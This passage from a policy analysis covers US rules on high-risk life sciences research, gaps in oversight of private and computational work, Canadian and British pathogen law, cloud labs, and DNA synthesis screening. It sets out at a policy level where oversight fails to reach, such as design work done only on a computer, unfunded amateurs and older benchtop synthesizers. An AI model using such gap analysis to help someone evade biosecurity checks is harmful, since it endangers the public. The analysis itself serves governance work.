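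But the new definition is harder to follow than a list. The government will not fund work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but after a special review it can fund work that "could potentially result" in one. The policy defines a potential outcome as one that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", but it never defines a substantial risk. Scientists therefore have to guess when a project is too risky to be funded even with a review. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy's implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective criteria that both human experts and AI reviewers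 could apply.

### What happens to a proposal

Before submitting a federal grant proposal, a university biologist must decide whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, potentially so, or neither, and attest to the answer in writing. The university confirms that someone has evaluated the proposal, and its designated official certifies that the application is accurate. Universities must check all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research, not only projects that look risky, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

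If the answer is "potentially", the biologist takes the project to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. Together they must write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the proposal goes to the funding agency.

The agency checks the attestations on every proposal it is considering and looks for risky projects that the applicants missed. If a project is potentially dangerous, the agency asks the biologist and the committee for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan has to change the experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, not just add better locks and air filters.

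The file then goes to one independent third-party review body for the whole government. Its members are to include officials and specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and it should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. A single body should produce more consistent decisions than separate reviews in each agency, but its independence is limited because the funding agencies set it up and still make the final decision. Britschgi notes that fully independent oversight, outside the department that pays for the research, would require an act of Congress.

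If the biologist gets the grant, the university committee checks at least once a year that the work follows the plan. If the experiments become dangerous, the biologist must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

Most proposals will presumably carry a negative attestation and never reach the review body. The body may audit up to 25% of these attestations at random each year to catch false or mistaken ones. A false attestation therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of being audited, and no chance if the body chooses not to audit. Someone who gave false answers on four proposals would have at most a 68% chance of being audited at least once. The auditors would also have to recognize the problem, using a definition that experts interpret differently.

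### How a funding condition gets its force

Under the new policy, an agency can stop a grant and can also bar a researcher or an institution from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. It may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's, which gives a university a strong reason to watch its own laboratories. A scientist can lose both current funding and future eligibility even for an honest mistake, such as not reporting an experiment because they failed to recognize that it had unexpectedly become dangerous.

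The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, could also deter false attestations. It covers people who make false statements that are material to a payment, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. A defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and a private whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share of the proceeds. The policy has agencies add a term to every life sciences grant and contract in which the recipient confirms that compliance is material to payment. A laboratory member who knew an attestation was false could then bring a fraud case, which may worry a dishonest applicant more than a random audit would.

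The government uses the Act to enforce conditions that have little to do with the quality of the goods or research it buys. On November 3, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace over alleged cybersecurity failings, according to Friling Law's *Weekly Regulatory Update* (2026). Gain-of-function cases would be harder to win. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot make a requirement material just by labeling it so, and that courts should consider whether officials refuse to pay when they learn of violations. Prosecutors would also have to show that the applicant knew the attestation was false or didn't care whether it was. That is difficult when reasonable scientists could disagree about whether a risk was "substantial."

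These penalties largely solve the authority problem for people who take federal money, but institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight.

### What agencies delivered by the deadlines

Little of this can work until agencies set it up, and the policy gave them a timetable.

| Deadline | What was due |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 (90 days) | The single review body |
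| November 17, 2026 (120 days) | Guidance for research institutions; lists of entities of concern |
| January 16, 2027 (180 days) | University committees; new grant and contract terms; guidance specific to each department |

The policy's two deadlines for guidance are confusing. One passage gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, while another gives heads of departments 180 days to issue guidance suited to their own missions. These could be separate documents, but the policy does not explain how they differ. NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120-day deadline. Universities have 180 days to set up their committees, so guidance issued at 120 days would leave them 60 days to act on it, and guidance issued at 180 days would leave them none.

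Agencies do not appear to have announced the review body, the guidance or the lists by early December 2026, although they may have acted without much publicity. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the agency's own requirements as forthcoming. A Jones Day (2026) newsletter published on November 17, the day of the 120-day deadline, mentions no agency guidance in its entry on the policy, but this is weak evidence because the firm may have written the entry earlier.

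Some research remains restricted while the policy is delayed. NIH is keeping the projects it flagged in 2025 on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist, so some scientists have now waited well over a year for a decision. The delay mainly hurts these scientists, including any whose work turns out to be harmless.

### The objection about preparedness

Many infectious disease specialists think the policy will make the country less safe. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argued that shutting down the broad categories of research the policy defines would impede the response to future outbreaks. Scientists alter viruses partly to learn which natural mutations to watch for and whether existing vaccines would still work, and those experiments can involve outcomes that the policy lists. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down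 ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

The government answers that some experiments are too dangerous to run, whatever scientists might learn from them. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) argued that such work could endanger American lives and pose a substantial risk to national security. The policy expressly allows the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. Work that is only potentially dangerous can still get funding after review,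 and agencies can ask for a decision within 30 days when an emergency or national security requires it.

This answers only part of the objection, because an exemption for developing a vaccine does not necessarily protect the earlier research that shows which vaccine to develop. The policy is also inconsistent about benefits. Its introduction rules out some research "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. If reviewers follow the footnote, the ban may be fairly narrow. If they follow the introduction and read the seven outcomes literally, the microbiologists are probably right. NIH's list of 40 suspended projects gives them some reason to worry.

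### Where computational work falls

The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet the definition, even if the agent is "the result of in silico research". Purely computational work is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". This exemption explicitly covers building models and using them to design "novel forms of biological agents". Research involves an entity of concern if it takes place in a country of concern, or if an institution or individual of concern conducts it outside the United States.

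Two hypothetical projects illustrate the boundary of research oversight. Both involve a bacteriophage that infects only a harmless soil bacterium. In the computer project, a federally funded university group uses a model to predict which changes would keep the virus intact for longer at room temperature, then publishes a ranked list of designs and does no laboratory work. In the laboratory project, the group does the same work, then orders DNA for the ten best designs, makes the viruses and measures how long they stay intact.

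The full definition applies to the laboratory project because the group plans to make something. Read literally, the policy counts a bacteriophage as a biological agent because the phage harms a living organism, and greater stability is one of the seven outcomes. But a more stable virus that infects a harmless soil bacterium is very unlikely to cause serious harm to society. The researcher can therefore truthfully give a negative attestation, and the project can proceed with no review beyond the university's own check and perhaps an audit.

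The computer project seems to need an attestation too, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. But the funding ban does not apply to it, and would not apply even if the group had started with a virus capable of causing an epidemic. The laboratory project would then be ineligible or go to the review body, while the group could still do the computer project and would not clearly need a special review. This is so even though the policy counts an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread, among the possible consequences for society. Yet if a listed foreign institution carried out part of the harmless bacteriophage study abroad, the government could not fund the study. For purely computational work, the ban depends on who takes part and where, not on how dangerous the design is.

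The exemption has a sensible basis. A design can't infect anyone, most computational biology is useful, and reviewers couldn't keep up with a rule that covered all of it. The clause also applies to honest scientists at the right time, when they are about to turn a design into an organism. But it works only if whoever designs the agent, or builds it later, applies for federal money. A group can publish dangerous designs, or a model that produces them, without proposing to build anything, and anyone can then use them, including people who never fill in an attestation.

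In one respect, the July policy is less demanding than the Biden administration policy it replaced. The Biden administration had encouraged institutions to oversee the riskiest models. Walsh and Gronvall report that it had also ordered guidance on in silico research by April 2026 and asked the biosecurity advisory board how to judge the risks. The July policy contains neither guidance on in silico research nor criteria for judging its risks. It leaves the subject to a White House group that will monitor AI and biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

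In August 2026, NIH also proposed replacing its guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA with a policy on biohazards in general, including natural pathogens and toxins. The new policy would cover many more experiments, but it would still apply only to research "in laboratory settings" (NIH 2026), which excludes projects done entirely on a computer.

### What virologists thought

Scientists who work with viruses would mostly agree with the exemption, judging by interviews that Walsh and Gronvall conducted between May and July 2024. They contacted 84 people, mainly people who had published on virology policy, and interviewed 21 for about 45 minutes each. They excluded one interview, with an epidemiologist who had little hands-on virology experience. The remaining 20 interviewees came from 17 American institutions, and 19 of them were academic virologists.

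Walsh and Gronvall asked everyone whether any experiments should be off-limits even on a computer. Almost all opposed a fixed list. Some reasoned that the real danger comes from laboratory work, which already has safety and security rules. A few thought that certain computational work should take place only in a controlled setting, or that people studying some pathogens should not expect privacy. Several also doubted that AI could make pathogens worse, since nature already does this well and scientists can't do it routinely.

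Most of the virologists asked also said that laboratory data would be necessary to show that a model could design a new pathogen, and none thought that computational results alone would be enough. They found the term "novel pathogen" ambiguous, because it could mean a slight variant of a known virus or something with an entirely new function. The government would face the same difficulty if it tried to regulate models by what they can design.

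These opinions deserve some weight, but they are old for this subject and come from a small group. Three-quarters of the people contacted did not take part. Most of the virologists did not use AI routinely, few knew much about the policy debate, and many expected to change their minds. Researchers have since used AI to write bacteriophage genomes, which are far from a human pathogen but weaken the argument that AI cannot design working viruses. The argument that laboratory rules will catch dangerous designs holds only where those rules apply.

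### Testing models for the same outcomes

The list of outcomes could also help officials examine the models themselves. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) took the research categories in the Biden administration's 2024 policy, nine for dual-use research and four for pandemic pathogens, and worked out what an AI model would have to do to contribute to each. They want developers to test for these capabilities before releasing a model, starting with those that could lead to a pandemic.

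They prefer capabilities to lists of pathogens for much the same reason that the government dropped its list a year later. The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy cover all nine of the older dual-use categories, so the same tests would fit that policy.

The tests would be new, because a model that handles only DNA or protein sequences can't answer written questions as a language model can. Evaluators would have to give it computational tasks instead. The developers of Evo 2, for instance, adapted an existing performance benchmark for their biosecurity evaluation. Pannu and colleagues also want developers to decide in advance what score would be unacceptable and how they would respond, such as by restricting access or removing dangerous knowledge from the model. Otherwise a developer could get a worrying result and release the model anyway.

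Agencies could probably start by using their existing powers to make these tests a condition of grants that fund biological models. This would cover many academic developers, who tend to publish their code and weights, but it would miss privately funded companies.

The harder problem is finding out whether a test is accurate. The virologists wanted laboratory evidence, but making a suspected dangerous virus to check a model's prediction would create the hazard the test was meant to prevent. Pannu and colleagues describe a possible alternative, "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which would measure the same skill without the dangerous experiment. In 2025 there were no standardized tests of this kind and no agreed thresholds. Scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the AI capabilities the paper listed as examples, so most models might well have passed. Pannu and colleagues saw this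 as a good reason to test them, because a reliable finding that most biological models are harmless would let regulators leave those models alone.

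## Laboratories that federal funding rules do not reach

The July 2026 research policy works through grant agreements, so it cannot bind a company funded by investors, a laboratory funded only by foundation grants, or a person working in a garage. The U.S. government acknowledges this in the policy's first footnote and calls for "additional statutory action" to stop dangerous gain-of-function research by all American entities.

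Nobody knows how much research falls outside the federal funding rules. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 Gryphon Scientific study, which estimated that roughly a quarter of American research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. It is unclear how much of that research is risky enough to matter. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* finds both a regulatory gap and a visibility gap, meaning that officials can't restrict the work and may not know it is happening.

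The select agent program listed 68 agents and toxins in August 2024. A private laboratory that holds none of them doesn't have to register, even if it operates at high containment, so the program's register gives only a minimum count of the country's high-containment laboratories.

### What the July policy requires of private work

Suppose three laboratories want to make the same unlisted virus more transmissible, in a way that meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The first is at a university that has federal life sciences grants, but a foundation is paying for this project. The second is a start-up with no federal money, and the third belongs to an amateur.

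The university must check all its life sciences research against the definition, whoever pays for it. It must report the foundation's project to its main federal life sciences funder, which passes the report on to the White House annually. If the university fails to report, it can lose its grants. But the policy does not require the university to stop the experiment, because the ban applies only to federal money. The university is "strongly encouraged" to have procedures for preventing and stopping such work. Most universities would probably refuse the project anyway, since they would have to describe it to an agency that decides on their other grants.

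The policy is less clear about what a company with one small federal grant must do. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that one passage requires a review committee only at institutions whose federally funded work might be dangerous, while another requires a committee at every institution with federal life sciences funding.

The policy places no duties on the start-up or the amateur, though the government warns institutions without federal funding that failing to adopt equivalent oversight may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. A start-up that hopes to sell vaccines to the government might take that warning seriously, but the amateur has no reason to. The scientist could also easily avoid the university's reporting duty by moving the project to a separate company that takes no federal money.

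The executive order behind the policy went further than the policy itself. It called for a public source of information on dangerous research, including privately funded work where the law allowed. The policy instead has institutions report private projects to agencies, which treat the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. The order also told agencies to require every grant recipient to certify that it does not take part in or fund certain risky research that violates the order. The policy's list of required grant terms omits this certification. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the certification covers dangerous gain-of-function research everywhere or only abroad.

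NIH's draft biosafety policy would require institutions to give NIH a written assurance, valid for four years, that they comply. But the policy would remain a condition of NIH awards, so it also would not cover laboratories that take no NIH money.

### The overdue strategy for private research

Section 5 of President Trump's May 2025 executive order gave the White House science office 180 days, until November 1, 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal funding. The strategy also had to cover other life sciences research that could seriously harm society, and the screening of DNA orders outside federally funded settings. If the government lacked the legal authority for any of this, officials had to send the president a legislative proposal by the same date.

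The White House does not appear to have published the strategy by early December 2026, thirteen months after the deadline. Robert Redfield, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Robert Moffit of the Heritage Foundation complained about the delay in the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* before the July policy came out. The policy announced that an interagency working group would explore regulatory and legislative options, and Jones Day's November newsletter reports nothing more recent. The legislative proposal may exist, because the order asks officials to send it to the president, not to publish it. Still, the footnote in the July policy shows that officials already know they need a statute.

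The Risky Research Review Act, sponsored by Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters, would not fill this gap. The bill, which a Senate committee approved by 11 votes to 2, would create a board of eight specialists to decide whether agencies may fund high-risk life sciences projects. This would improve oversight because the agencies that fund the research would no longer make the final decision, and a later president could not abolish the board by executive order. But the board would rule only on federal funding, so start-ups and amateurs who work without it could carry on as before.

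The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, the stalled bill on DNA screening, comes a little closer. It would also require an assessment of federal biosecurity powers and a plan to address the gaps, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. But the executive branch would have to carry out the plan within current law. For private laboratories, the assessment would probably confirm the point already made in the footnote.

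### Laws that apply whoever pays

Canada regulates human pathogens regardless of who funds the work. The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) bars individuals and organizations from knowingly possessing, using, producing, storing, transferring or importing a human pathogen or toxin without a license from the health minister, with certain exemptions. If the virus in the example can cause disease in people, all three laboratories would normally need a license. The law covers universities, hospitals, drug companies and food manufacturers, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026).

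For offences involving pathogens that pose a moderate risk to individuals, known as Risk Group 2, the usual maximum penalty is a fine of $250,000 and six months in prison. For more dangerous pathogens, it is $1 million and five years. Someone who deliberately releases a pathogen and causes a death, or is likely to cause one, can go to prison for life.

The Act also handles new organisms better than the American select agent list. It covers any microorganism, nucleic acid or protein that belongs in Risk Group 2 or higher, whether or not the government has listed it, and it expressly includes synthetic forms. The Act defines "producing" a pathogen as creating it by any method. If someone used an AI model to design a new virus that could seriously harm people, the Act would apply as soon as they made the virus.

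The word "knowingly" is a weakness, because the maker of a new organism may not know its risk group until someone tests it. The Act partly addresses this. Anyone who inadvertently produces a pathogen during otherwise lawful work must tell the minister without delay, then dispose of it or, unless it is banned outright, transfer it to a licensed facility.

The design itself needs no license, because a sequence file is not a microorganism, nucleic acid or protein, and the Act has no provision on AI models or design software. Its preamble, which Parliament amended in March 2026, recognizes the importance of preventing the theft of sensitive information about pathogens, but a preamble does not create duties. Inspectors can demand electronic data when they check compliance, so they could read a design connected with regulated laboratory work, but they have no similar reason to examine a group that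 only produces designs.

Britain regulates genetic modification regardless of who funds the research or whether the organism causes disease. The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 apply to work with modified organisms behind physical, chemical or biological barriers. Before starting, the person responsible must assess the risks to health and the environment and tell the authorities which premises will be used. Higher-risk work needs a separate notification, and work with microorganisms needs official consent if it falls in the two most dangerous of four classes. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, enforces the rules. Separate regulations on hazardous substances cover natural pathogens.

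In Canada, the group in the earlier example, whose bacteriophage infects only a harmless soil bacterium, could build its altered viruses without a pathogen license because they cannot infect people. In Britain, it would need a risk assessment and registered premises. Neither law would apply while the group was only ranking designs on a computer, since a design is not an organism.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | A new AI-designed pathogen, once made | Design on a computer |
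|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research policy, July 2026 | Those who take federal life sciences money | Risk of one of seven outcomes, with serious harm to society | Covered if it meets the definition | Banned only if an entity of concern takes part |
| US select agent rules | Everyone | Holding, using or transferring a listed agent | Covered only if the list includes it | Not covered |
| Canada's pathogens Act | Everyone | Most activities with a human pathogen or toxin | Covered if it belongs in Risk Group 2 or higher | Not covered |
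| Britain's contained use rules | Everyone | Making or using a modified organism | Covered if genetically modified | Not covered |

Canada and Britain have closed the coverage gap for laboratory work without a law on AI. As in the United States, their rules still apply only when physical materials or activities are involved.

### Cloud and self-driving laboratories

Customers of a cloud laboratory send it instructions over the internet. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result, and robots carry it out. According to Asia Times, the need for hands-on laboratory skill is likely to shrink as remote facilities become cheaper and researchers can send them AI-generated designs.

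In these laboratories, the customer knows what an experiment is for but never sees the equipment, while the operator controls the equipment but may not know what a sequence does or why the customer wants it. Most safety rules are written as if one person has all of this knowledge.

In the United States, responsibility for an experiment depends on who funds it and which agent it uses. Under the July policy, a scientist with a federal grant who sends work to another laboratory must still attest to the nature of the project and ensure proper oversight of the people who work on it, including collaborating partners. The duties of a commercial laboratory's operator are less certain, because the policy does not specify whether fees from a grant holder make the laboratory a recipient of federal funds. The operator must register if the experiment uses a select agent. When no select agent is involved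 and both the customer and the operator are private, neither has a duty under the policy or the select agent rules. Workplace safety law still protects the operator's employees, but it gives the operator little reason to ask what the customer intends.

Canada began to deal with remote work when it amended its pathogen and toxin law in March 2026. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *New Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026) calls this the law's first major update since 2015. A license holder must keep a list of everyone authorized to access the facility, including by remote connection, and give it to the minister on request. The holder must also explain the license conditions to everyone who carries out the licensed work, and those people must comply with them.

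This makes the operator answerable for what happens in the building, but the Act does not settle whether the customer is responsible too. Someone who instructs a robot to grow a virus is arguably using or producing it, which would make the customer responsible as well. The Act also does not clearly require a remote customer to have a security clearance. People need a clearance, or an escort who has one, to "enter" areas where laboratories handle certain especially dangerous agents. The Act expressly counts a remote connection as entry for inspectors, but it has no matching provision for customers.

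The Government of Canada could fix this without a new act of Parliament, because it can make regulations on the screening of people with remote access. It has yet to work out many of the details. Kimby Barton, a director general at the Public Health Agency, told a parliamentary committee that many provisions affecting facilities would come through regulations after further consultation, according to openparliament.ca.

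Self-driving laboratories raise a harder problem because the software may choose an experiment that no person had in mind. If that experiment produces a more dangerous pathogen, it would be difficult to prove that either the customer or the operator "knowingly" produced it. Canada's general duty to take all reasonable precautions might apply to an operator who had set no limits on the software, although someone would first have to decide what limits are reasonable. The July policy in the United States requires researchers to stop as soon as their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research. That requirement depends on a person watching the work, and there may be no one watching in a laboratory that runs all night.

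### Accidents and the gray zone

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories. These would include preprogrammed "stop conditions" under which an experiment halts until someone has reviewed it.

The recommendation is part of GovAI's broader argument that policymakers have focused on deliberate misuse of AI and paid too little attention to accidents. GovAI points out that accidents have long occurred in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programs. It argues that AI enables more people to attempt advanced biology, so the number of accidents may rise even if most newcomers mean well.

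GovAI is especially concerned about what it calls the gray zone, which includes under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and new companies without biosafety staff. They work with dangerous materials at the edge of the usual safety procedures or outside them, and their intentions are harmless or ambiguous. Many presumably have no federal grant, so American funding rules do not cover them, and a system designed to look for terrorists might miss them too. Safety training, physical containment and reports of near misses would reduce accidents and make this work more visible. These measures could also expose some deliberate misuse, but GovAI does not consider them a substitute for measures aimed directly at catastrophic attacks.

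The argument depends partly on how many newcomers AI brings into laboratories, and there is little evidence on that. In the randomized trial described earlier, the AI group showed no clear advantage on the whole workflow, though Asia Times notes that it succeeded more often on most individual tasks and finished some steps faster, most notably growing cells. GovAI's argument predicts this kind of partial competence, which could be dangerous because a person can learn to grow something before learning to contain it.

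Most of GovAI's other proposals would reach these laboratories through organizations they depend on. AI companies would require proof of biosafety standards before giving a user access to models with high-risk biological capabilities. Insurers, investors and grant-makers would check a laboratory's safety before insuring or funding it. The start-up in the earlier example would find these checks hard to avoid, because it needs investors and probably wants the best models. The amateur could avoid them more easily, because an amateur needs no investor or insurer and can download an open model.

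GovAI also wants a central registry of AI-related biological accidents and near misses, built on existing systems such as the select agent program's. Canada is better placed to build one because every license holder there must already report accidental releases, missing pathogens and suspected infections, whoever funds the work. In the United States, NIH's draft policy would collect incident reports only from institutions that NIH supports. Private laboratories without select agents could join a registry voluntarily, but those with the worst safety records would have the least reason to join.

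### What Congress would have to extend

For laboratory work, extending an existing statute would probably be enough. The select agent program already covers some private facilities and reviews their safety plans, and the Health Department's inspector general can fine violators. Congress could extend the program from named agents to any agent that poses a comparable danger, or it could make the July policy's ban binding on everyone and have the program's staff enforce it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, and the government's biosecurity advisory board have recommended extending oversight to private research in some circumstances.

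The hard part would be deciding what the law covers. A funding agency can use a phrase like "substantial risk" because it can turn down a doubtful proposal without accusing anyone of a crime. A law that carries prison sentences has to be clearer, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague. Canada combines a broad definition with a public registry of known pathogens and their risk groups. A court there can't convict someone of an offense involving a registered pathogen unless the registry was reasonably accessible to them at the time. Congress could do something similar by listing known agents and requiring people to get a ruling before making a new one that might qualify.

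Congress would also have to decide how much work the law should cover. Canada's licensing system starts at Risk Group 2, which includes pathogens that can cause serious disease but are unlikely to. Requiring a license for all such work in the United States would bring in many ordinary hospital, industrial and teaching laboratories. That would be a new regime in practice, even if Congress passed it as an amendment. A law limited to the seven dangerous outcomes would affect far fewer people.

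The Congressional Research Service warns that wider oversight could raise costs for agencies and private laboratories, and reports the argument that it might drive research to countries with looser rules. Canada's experience should help test these concerns because its Act has been in force since 2015, but Canadian officials have not yet assessed what the 2026 amendments will cost facilities. The risk of driving work abroad is a good reason to keep a law narrow, but a weaker reason to have no law, because federally funded scientists already face stricter rules than their private competitors.

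None of these changes would cover work done entirely on a computer. They would cover the amateur's laboratory in principle, but officials would struggle to find it. Even Canadian inspectors need the occupant's consent or a warrant to enter a home, and they can't seek a warrant for a laboratory they don't know exists. A licensing law would let the government prosecute the amateur after the experiment. To prevent it, officials would mostly have to rely on someone who deals with the amateur directly, such as the company that sells the DNA.

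## Extending DNA synthesis screening to every supplier

The rules for screening DNA orders are the clearest test of extending oversight step by step. American officials first wrote screening guidance in 2010 and have strengthened it three times since, always under existing powers. The written checks are now much stricter, but officials still cannot impose them on a supplier whose customers take no federal money.

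### One order from start to finish

Suppose a university researcher developing a vaccine orders a gene for a surface protein of a dangerous virus. The gene is 1,500 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) long. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If nothing matched, the supplier would make the DNA, as it presumably would for the harmless bacteriophage designs in the earlier example.

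This order does match a sequence of concern. People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need such sequences, so a match does not prove bad intent. Gammack, who heads a DNA synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use. Staff may look up the researcher's publications, confirm the university post and search sanctions lists. If something is unclear, they ask for more information. They then fill or refuse the order and keep a record that investigators could use if the DNA later turned up somewhere it should not be.

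The 2024 US framework allowed suppliers to exempt sequences that met the definition of a sequence of concern but posed no known risk, according to a guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Without such exemptions, staff would spend much of their time investigating harmless orders.

Free software can check thousands of nucleotides a second, and *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that no supplier can now credibly call sequence checks too expensive. Checking customers costs more, because people still do most of it by hand. The report's writers are advocates as well as experts, since they work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds screening projects.

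### From guidance to a funding condition

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. Scientists announced in 2002 that they had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and by the mid-2000s private developers were writing screening software for suppliers (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Leading suppliers later agreed on a common protocol through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group.

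The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its first screening guidance in October 2010, when no other national government had issued any, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. HHS recommended that suppliers of double-stranded DNA check their customers and compare orders with the government's lists of select agents and export-controlled pathogens. The draft seems to have attracted little attention, as HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) records 22 individual responses to it.

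The guidance was voluntary, but it was still slow to change. HHS took thirteen years, until 2023, to finish revising it, and by then customers could assemble short fragments that the first version had largely ignored. This delay weakens a reasonable argument for keeping the guidance voluntary. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that guidelines and industry best practices would work better than regulations, which take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves quickly.

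The revised guidance from HHS (2023) was still voluntary, but it covered more kinds of synthetic DNA and RNA and more of the people who handle them. It recommended that everyone who passes on a sequence of concern verify the recipient and keep a record. It also recommended that makers of benchtop synthesizers check their customers and have the machines identify sequences of concern before making them.

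In April 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) made these recommendations a funding condition. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that followed it. OSTP planned two stages. From April 26, 2025, suppliers would check every stretch of 200 nucleotides against government lists and verify any customer whose order matched. From October 13, 2026, they would check stretches of 50 nucleotides and look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even from unlisted organisms, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains.

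The weak point was enforcement, because suppliers chose their own software and declared their own compliance. IFP reports that independent testers later placed trial orders and found that some suppliers who claimed to screen did not do so adequately. A public study from 2025 had suggested the same about many suppliers. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP describes unpublished studies, including one that IFP's authors worked on, that support the general finding.

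The change of administration then left the framework's future uncertain. President Trump rescinded the Biden order behind it in January 2025, and on May 5, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he ordered OSTP to revise or replace it within 90 days. OSTP missed that deadline by 15 months. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) noted that more than 400 days had passed since the May order and asked whether a replacement existed. The date for the second stage also arrived without the guidance promised to suppliers, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). The White House replaced the framework three weeks later.

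| Year | Instrument | Legal form | Main addition | Who checks the suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | HHS guidance | Voluntary | Checks of customers and of double-stranded DNA | Nobody |
| 2023 | Revised HHS guidance | Voluntary | Other DNA and RNA, recipients, benchtop machines | Nobody |
| 2024 | OSTP framework | Funding condition | Federally funded buyers must use suppliers that comply | Suppliers themselves |
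| 2026 | National screening policy | Funding condition | Certification, verified software, penalties | NIST tests software and suppliers |
| Proposed | S. 3741 | Statute | All suppliers selling to US customers | Auditors and testers under federal rules |

Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. Many of the 18 were nonbinding bills, letters and reports, so the count is a better measure of interest than of regulation.

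### What the November 2026 policy requires

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, and will phase it in over 340 days, with full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, gives the most detailed account. The policy requires people and institutions with federal life sciences funding, including those who receive it through another grant holder, to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

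To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener (a screening program or service) that NIST, the federal standards institute, has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST is to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that identifies them, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get around their checks.

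From October 2027, the vaccine researcher's order would therefore be handled differently. The supplier could no longer choose its screening software freely. If the gene matched a sequence of concern, the screener would report the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier would separately report any concern it could not resolve. An official who receives reports from many suppliers might notice a pattern that no single company could see, although the reports would cover only flagged orders. A researcher who bought from an uncertified supplier would face much the same penalties as under the July research policy, including up to five years without federal funding.

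The biggest change is for benchtop synthesizers. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but once a laboratory owned one, it could print DNA without ordering it from anyone. Under the new policy, the machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This closes a trigger gap for new machines but not for those already in laboratories, because the policy only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. IFP says that nobody anywhere works full-time on securing benchtop machines, that relatively few are in use so far, and that adding controls now would be far easier than retrofitting thousands later.

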